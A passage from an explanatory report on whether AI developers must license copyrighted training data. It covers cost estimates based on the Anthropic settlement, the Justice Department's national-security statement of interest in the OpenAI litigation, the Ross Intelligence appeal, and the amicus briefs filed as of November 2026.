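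The two sides also disagree about what the existing deals prove. Sag argued that many are payments for access, not for permission to train. Reddit, for instance, sold OpenAI and Google a reliable feed of its users' posts, although it doesn't own the copyright in them. Stratton suspected that companies avoid calling a deal a training licence because an established market for such licences would weaken their fair use defence under the fourth factor. Most contracts are private, so outsiders cannot easily check either claim.

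Sag (2026) mainly objects that licensing is unworkable when there are billions of owners. *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, from October 2026, calls clearing rights on this scale "literally impossible". Supporters of licensing often point to ASCAP, which collects fees for songwriters and passes them on. But ASCAP knows which songs people play, and it saves money by not writing cheques for less than $100. Nobody can reliably tell which of billions of web pages shaped a chatbot's answer, so a similar body for AI would have to split its income almost evenly, and most shares would be too small to be worth sending.

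The Authors Guild says developers need not license everything. It asks for payment mainly for professional work, and accepts that training on social media posts, user comments and corporate websites generally does not reduce their value. Stratton set the same limit. The evidence supports both the publishers' claim that developers can license professional work and Sag's claim that they cannot license the internet.

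Copyright protects a forum comment as automatically as a novel. But the fourth fair use factor, the effect on a work's market, would let a court treat them differently, because novels have a market that training might harm and most comments have none. If courts made that distinction, American developers would keep free access to most of the web and have to pay for the rest. Premise 3 would hold only if courts rejected fair use for all kinds of text, or if developers could not get licences for the professional work in time.

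Time may be the more serious problem in a race. According to reporting that Stratton cites, Meta's managers, lawyers and engineers discussed licences with publishers, artists and news organisations and concluded that negotiating them "would take too long", not that it was impossible. They also considered buying the publisher Simon & Schuster to get its books.

### What licences might cost

A settlement provides a rough way to estimate the bill. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. The settlement covered about half a million books, which works out at about $3,000 each. The news publishers suing OpenAI assert rights in 10.8 million works. At the same price, those works would cost:

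10.8 million × $3,000 = $32.4 billion

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a combined total of up to about $740 billion on data centres, equipment and other capital projects in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The news publishers' works would cost about 4% of that. The bill would equal about 19% of the year's capital spending at Microsoft, OpenAI's co-defendant. A small company could not pay it, which supports OpenAI's warning that a licensing rule would favour the largest firms.

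A piracy settlement is not a licence price, however. Anthropic paid to avoid a trial over how it had obtained the books, after the judge had ruled that training on them was fair use. The sum reflects the damages a jury might have awarded, and paying it did not give Anthropic the right to use the books in future models. News articles are also much shorter than books. If an article has 800 words and a book 80,000, a price based on length would be $30 an article. The table applies both prices to the news publishers' works and to a hypothetical billion works from the wider web.

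| Works licensed | At $3,000 each | At $30 each |
|---|---|---|
| 10.8 million news works | $32.4 billion | $324 million |
| 1 billion web works | $3 trillion | $30 billion |

The largest companies could afford a billion works at $30 each, but they would still have to find a billion owners, agree terms and send the payments. Sag argues that this work would often cost more than the permission is worth. Anthropic told the Copyright Office, in comments Stratton quotes, that "most works are not actively managed and licensed in any way".

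Owners may also refuse to sell. One refusal would do little harm if Meta is right that training data is replaceable, but refusals by most large publishers could leave a model short of books or news. In its March submission, the Authors Guild asked for an exemption from antitrust law so that authors could license their work collectively. Collective licensing would make authors easier to find and pay, but it would also help them hold out together for a higher price.

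## Has the US government adopted the argument, and can a court use it?

By September 2026 the US government had adopted most of OpenAI's argument, though in weaker terms and without naming China. Courts can consider the argument to some extent, because the fourth fair use factor lets them weigh the public benefits of copying. But the Supreme Court has asked whether such benefits relate to creativity. Ross Intelligence told an appeals court that national security depended on fair use, and it lost its appeal in September 2026.

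### The official response before September 2026

The first official answer went largely against OpenAI. In May 2025 the US Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress on them, issued a report on generative AI training. The Office thought fair use would depend on the facts of each case. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the Office accepted that some training would qualify, particularly non-commercial research that does not let anyone reproduce the works. It considered fair use unlikely where a developer copies expressive works from pirate sources to generate competing content, especially if licences are reasonably available.

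The Office also drew a different conclusion about American leadership. It thought the country would best protect that leadership by supporting both its AI companies and its creative industries. The Trump administration tried to remove the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, shortly after the report appeared, and she was still contesting the removal in September 2026.

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled days apart on whether AI training was fair use. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use and called it "spectacularly" transformative, but he did not excuse Anthropic's collection of pirated books. In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, because the plaintiffs had offered almost no evidence of harm to their sales. He added that developers would usually have to pay for training material, since their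 models could flood the market with competing works. He did not decide the case on this theory of market dilution, and it does not bind other judges.

Neither judge rested his decision on national security. Just Security's *AI Copyright Wars Threaten U.S. Technological Primacy* predicted that the two rulings would have "enormous implications" for competition with China. They may, but that would not make the competition a legal reason for either ruling.

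The AI Action Plan, for which OpenAI had written its letter, came out on 23 July 2025 and made no recommendation on copyright. In his speech at the launch, however, President Trump said that an AI programme could not succeed if developers had to pay for every article and book, and that China was not paying. He also compared training to a person gaining knowledge from a book, much as OpenAI had done with its "freedom to learn". The speech had no legal force, but in it the president stated premises 2 and 3 himself.

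In March 2026 the White House published its National Policy Framework, a set of recommendations to Congress. The administration stated that training on copyrighted material does not violate copyright law, but supported letting the courts decide. It encouraged Congress to consider systems for collective licensing, which the Authors Guild had also wanted, but advised it not to legislate on when developers need a licence. Under this approach, rights holders could bargain together more easily, but they would have little leverage unless they first won in court.

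### The Justice Department's statement of interest

On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest in the OpenAI litigation in New York. The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) reproduces the statement in full. A federal statute allows the department to present the government's view in any pending suit without the judge's permission. Sag calls such a filing the government's equivalent of an amicus brief, a submission from a non-party. He notes that the government uses such statements sparingly and that the judge is free to ignore this one.

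The department raised national security near the beginning. It quoted a 2022 warning by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, that failing to adopt AI could hinder national security. Its examples were intelligence analysis, drones and the choice of missile targets. The department added that "foreign adversaries have similar goals". It concluded that legal rules which make it "significantly more difficult to develop a robust AI industry" threaten national security and favour adversaries "who are not so encumbered".

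The department did not name China in the statement. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, whose name heads the signatures, also referred only to "foreign adversaries" in a post about the filing, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026). Readers still took the reference to mean China, and Techdirt's *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* summed up the passage as a warning that "China will eat our lunch". Because it left China out, the department did not have to describe Chinese copyright law, which is looser in practice than American law but restricts some training.

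The department was more cautious about licensing than OpenAI had been. In a footnote, it took "no position on whether a licensing regime would be financially or logistically feasible". It then argued that even if paid licensing did not endanger the American AI industry, it would hamper innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage to competitors in countries that "do not consistently respect U.S. intellectual property law". Lehane had predicted the end of the race, but the department claimed only that paying for licences would slow American companies down, and it did not estimate by how much.

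The department also argued, as OpenAI had to the British government, that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licences. It added its own complaint that the fees would work as "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies". It expected AI to help small publications compete, for example by generating an illustration for a writer who could not pay a photographer.

Another footnote concerns section 1498 of Title 28. Under that statute, if a company infringes copyright while acting for the United States and with its authorisation or consent, the copyright owner cannot sue the company and must claim compensation from the government instead. The department said it was not contending that the government had authorised any of the copying in the case, or that any of it was "for the benefit of the United States".

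The disclaimer is a sensible precaution. Owners who claim under section 1498 can recover at least the minimum statutory damages, which are normally $750 a work. If each of the news publishers' 10.8 million works counted separately and qualified, the bill could reach:

10.8 million × $750 = $8.1 billion

But the statute also weakens premise 5, because Congress already allows the use of copyrighted works for the government without the owner's permission, at public expense. The department wanted the court to recognise a national interest in the copying, but made clear that the government owed nothing for it.

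### The rest of the statement

Most of the filing is ordinary copyright argument that does not depend on the security passage. The department mainly argued that a court should judge each use of a work separately, and it defended only the training, not the collection of works or the outputs. It called training transformative because the purpose is to build a tool from statistical patterns, whereas a newspaper article exists to inform readers. It argued that even if ChatGPT sometimes reproduced an article, that would be a matter for a separate claim about the output.

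Sag broadly agrees but finds the separation too rigid. He imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produces new stories closely copying their characters and plots. A court could hardly ignore those stories when deciding what the training was for. He does not think OpenAI is in that position. OpenAI offered supporting figures in a brief of 23 October 2026, telling the court that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one per 830,000 chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

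The department spent several pages attacking the theory of market dilution. It argued that copyright protects an author's expression, so a new article that copies none of that expression does no harm that the law recognises, even if it takes readers away. It gave the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. The department suggested that if Chhabria was right, Didion would have owed Hemingway money for every later book. The comparison leaves out scale, which Chhabria relied on, since one novelist cannot flood a market. The department also rejected the Copyright Office's reasoning in support of the theory, calling it "threadbare".

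### Which of OpenAI's requests did the government meet?

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the government to monitor litigation and weigh in, and the government did so with the statement of interest. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has also appealed to G20 officials for fair use, in line with OpenAI's request that the government shape copyright policy abroad. The AI Action Plan partly met the request for open government data by proposing secure access to restricted federal datasets. None of these measures clearly corresponds to OpenAI's request for an assessment of the data available to American firms.

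The match does not prove that OpenAI's letter caused any of this. Other companies wanted the same help, and in October 2025 an organisation backed by large technology companies urged the Justice Department to intervene in the copyright cases (Schliep 2025, *Tech-Backed Group Wants DOJ's Help In AI Copyright Cases*). The administration had also set out its own policy of American "dominance" in AI before OpenAI sent its letter, in an executive order of January 2025.

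### Does section 107 leave room for national security?

Section 107 does not mention national security, but judges may consider factors beyond the four it lists. The department made its argument under the fourth factor, the effect on the market. In Google v. Oracle (2021), the Supreme Court held that judges could consider "the public benefits the copying will likely produce" under this factor. Google had copied part of Oracle's Java software so that programmers could use skills they already had to write programs for Android phones.

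The Court also asked whether such benefits relate to copyright's concern with creative expression, and how important they are compared with the money the copyright owner is likely to lose. Google's copying did well on the first question because it helped people write new programs. AI developers can claim a similar benefit, since people use language models to write and edit, but a stronger military is a different kind of benefit. The Court did not rule out benefits unrelated to creativity, but nothing in the decision suggests that they could make copying fair use by themselves.

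In a sentence near the end of its statement, the department wrote that creative benefits "often overlap with national security interests", because language models can help officials draw inferences from facts such as those in New York Times articles. This connection is weak, because copyright already leaves officials free to use facts, and they could analyse them equally well with a model whose developer had paid the newspaper.

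That objection applies to most claims about the public benefits of AI. Without unlicensed training, developers might still build AI by paying for some of their data, in which case the only benefits that count are those that would be lost if they had to pay. Chhabria made a similar point in Kadrey, where he called it "ridiculous" to suggest that adverse copyright rulings would stop the technology. He reasoned that the companies expected to earn billions or even trillions of dollars from it, so they would find a way to pay for copyrighted works if they needed them as badly as they said.

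His answer is stronger for books than for the open web, which has billions of owners. The department could have made this point against him, but it took no position on whether licensing was feasible. That left the court without the government's view on the fact that matters most to the security argument.

The Supreme Court has also refused to excuse copying just because the material was important to the public. In Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises (1985), it ruled against a magazine that had printed passages from the unpublished memoirs of former president Gerald Ford, including his account of pardoning Richard Nixon. OpenAI can argue that its case is different, because the magazine printed the passages before Time could run an extract it had agreed to pay for. Still, the decision makes it harder to argue that a national interest is enough to make copying fair when the copyright owner has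 lost a sale.

The court also does not have to accept the department's reading of section 107. When the department dismissed the Copyright Office's report, it cited Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves and not defer to federal agencies. That rule applies to the department too. Judges often defer to the executive on factual questions of national security, but the passages the department quoted are about the military value of AI in general and contain no evidence about how licensing would affect it.

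One of the department's arguments against market dilution also works against its security argument. The department wrote that rewriting copyright principles for a new technology is "a policy question best left to the People and their elected representatives". If AI's threat to authors does not justify courts expanding owners' rights, a foreign adversary's threat to the United States presumably does not justify courts shrinking them. The department can reply that it asked for no change because training was already fair use under existing principles, but then it did not need the security argument.

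### What happened when a company tried it

Ross Intelligence, the start-up that had copied Thomson Reuters's legal summaries, made the argument to the federal appeals court in Philadelphia. Ross warned in its appeal brief, quoted by Law360, that the ruling against it risked ending an American lead in AI "that is fundamental to economic success and national security". In March 2026 it wrote to the judges again, citing a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department as proof that the government relies heavily on AI models. It argued that fair use in training was "paramount" to national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026).

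The court ruled against Ross on 29 September 2026, four weeks after the Justice Department filed its statement in New York. Writing for three judges in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) acknowledged that the case appeared to concern the future of AI legal technology, but wrote, "In truth, this is no more than an ordinary copyright case." The court held that Ross's use of the summaries was not fair because it served a highly similar purpose and Ross had hoped to compete directly with their owner.

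Ross was a poor test of the argument in one respect, because few people would believe that American security depended on a small legal search company, whereas the government does use general-purpose models like OpenAI's. The ruling also does not bind the court in New York. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sees the ruling as a warning to companies like OpenAI. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises it as a disservice to fair use.

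Sag would be surprised if a court cited the policy argument as its reason for reading section 107 in a particular way, but not if judges took account of it "below the surface". This would be hard to detect, because a judge worried about the AI race with China could give more weight to transformative use and never mention the race in the opinion. The headings of Sag's own submission to the court, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), concern transformative use and market harm, not the policy argument.

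### Replies to the government

Three House Democrats, Jamie Raskin, Jerrold Nadler and Hank Johnson, responded in a brief to the court, calling the department's position a blanket exemption that Congress had never authorised. "Blanket" is a reasonable description for the training stage, because the department wrote that its arguments apply "similarly to all parties" in the litigation, whether they publish news or books. However, the department also wrote that fair use depends on the specific facts of each case, and it left infringing outputs open to challenge.

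Congress authorised fair use and deliberately left courts free to adapt it to new technology, so a judge who finds training transformative is doing what section 107 allows. The objection that this is a question for Congress is stronger against the security argument, because Congress has never told judges to weigh the military value of an industry against an author's rights.

Other critics focused on how the department had reached its view. Fischer and Flynn (2026) reported in *Scoop: DOJ's copyright filing took key agencies by surprise* that the filing surprised the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office. In November Representative Chellie Pingree circulated a letter to Attorney General Todd Blanche, which six other Democrats also signed. They said they were "alarmed" that the department had not consulted the two agencies. Fischer (2026) reported in *Scoop: Democrats probe DOJ's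 role in OpenAI copyright fight* that they asked for all drafts of the statement and the names of any companies that had supplied material for it. They also asked why the department had intervened after the White House had supported leaving the matter to the courts.

That last question is easy to answer, because a court still makes the decision after hearing an opinion. The failure to consult is more serious. A statement of interest should represent the whole government, and the government's copyright experts had published a different view the year before. NOTUS's *‘Darn Unusual’ DOJ Filing Has the Trump Administration on Different Path* adds that the department had spent years favouring copyright owners. None of this makes the legal arguments wrong. Techdirt thinks they are right, but expects judges to be sceptical because of the department's conduct in other cases.

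### The litigation in November 2026

The statement went to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who has been handling about a dozen combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft since April 2025. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide fair use by summary judgment, without a trial. According to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026), he accepted 56 amicus briefs on 6 November. The filmmaker Ken Burns and the economist Joseph Stiglitz joined briefs for the copyright owners, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Library Association backed the AI companies.

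Cate Blanchett, who signed the March 2025 open letter to the White House, joined a brief that formally supports neither side but argues that training licences are workable. Harfield (2026), in *Majority of … Amicus Briefs Support Plaintiff Copyright Owners*, found that most of the briefs support the copyright owners. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that OpenAI has quoted 20 briefs in its own support, including the government's.

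Stein had not ruled as of November 2026. The losing side can appeal to the Second Circuit, which approved Google's scanning of books in 2015. The Justice Department relied throughout its statement on that decision, which contains no argument about national security.
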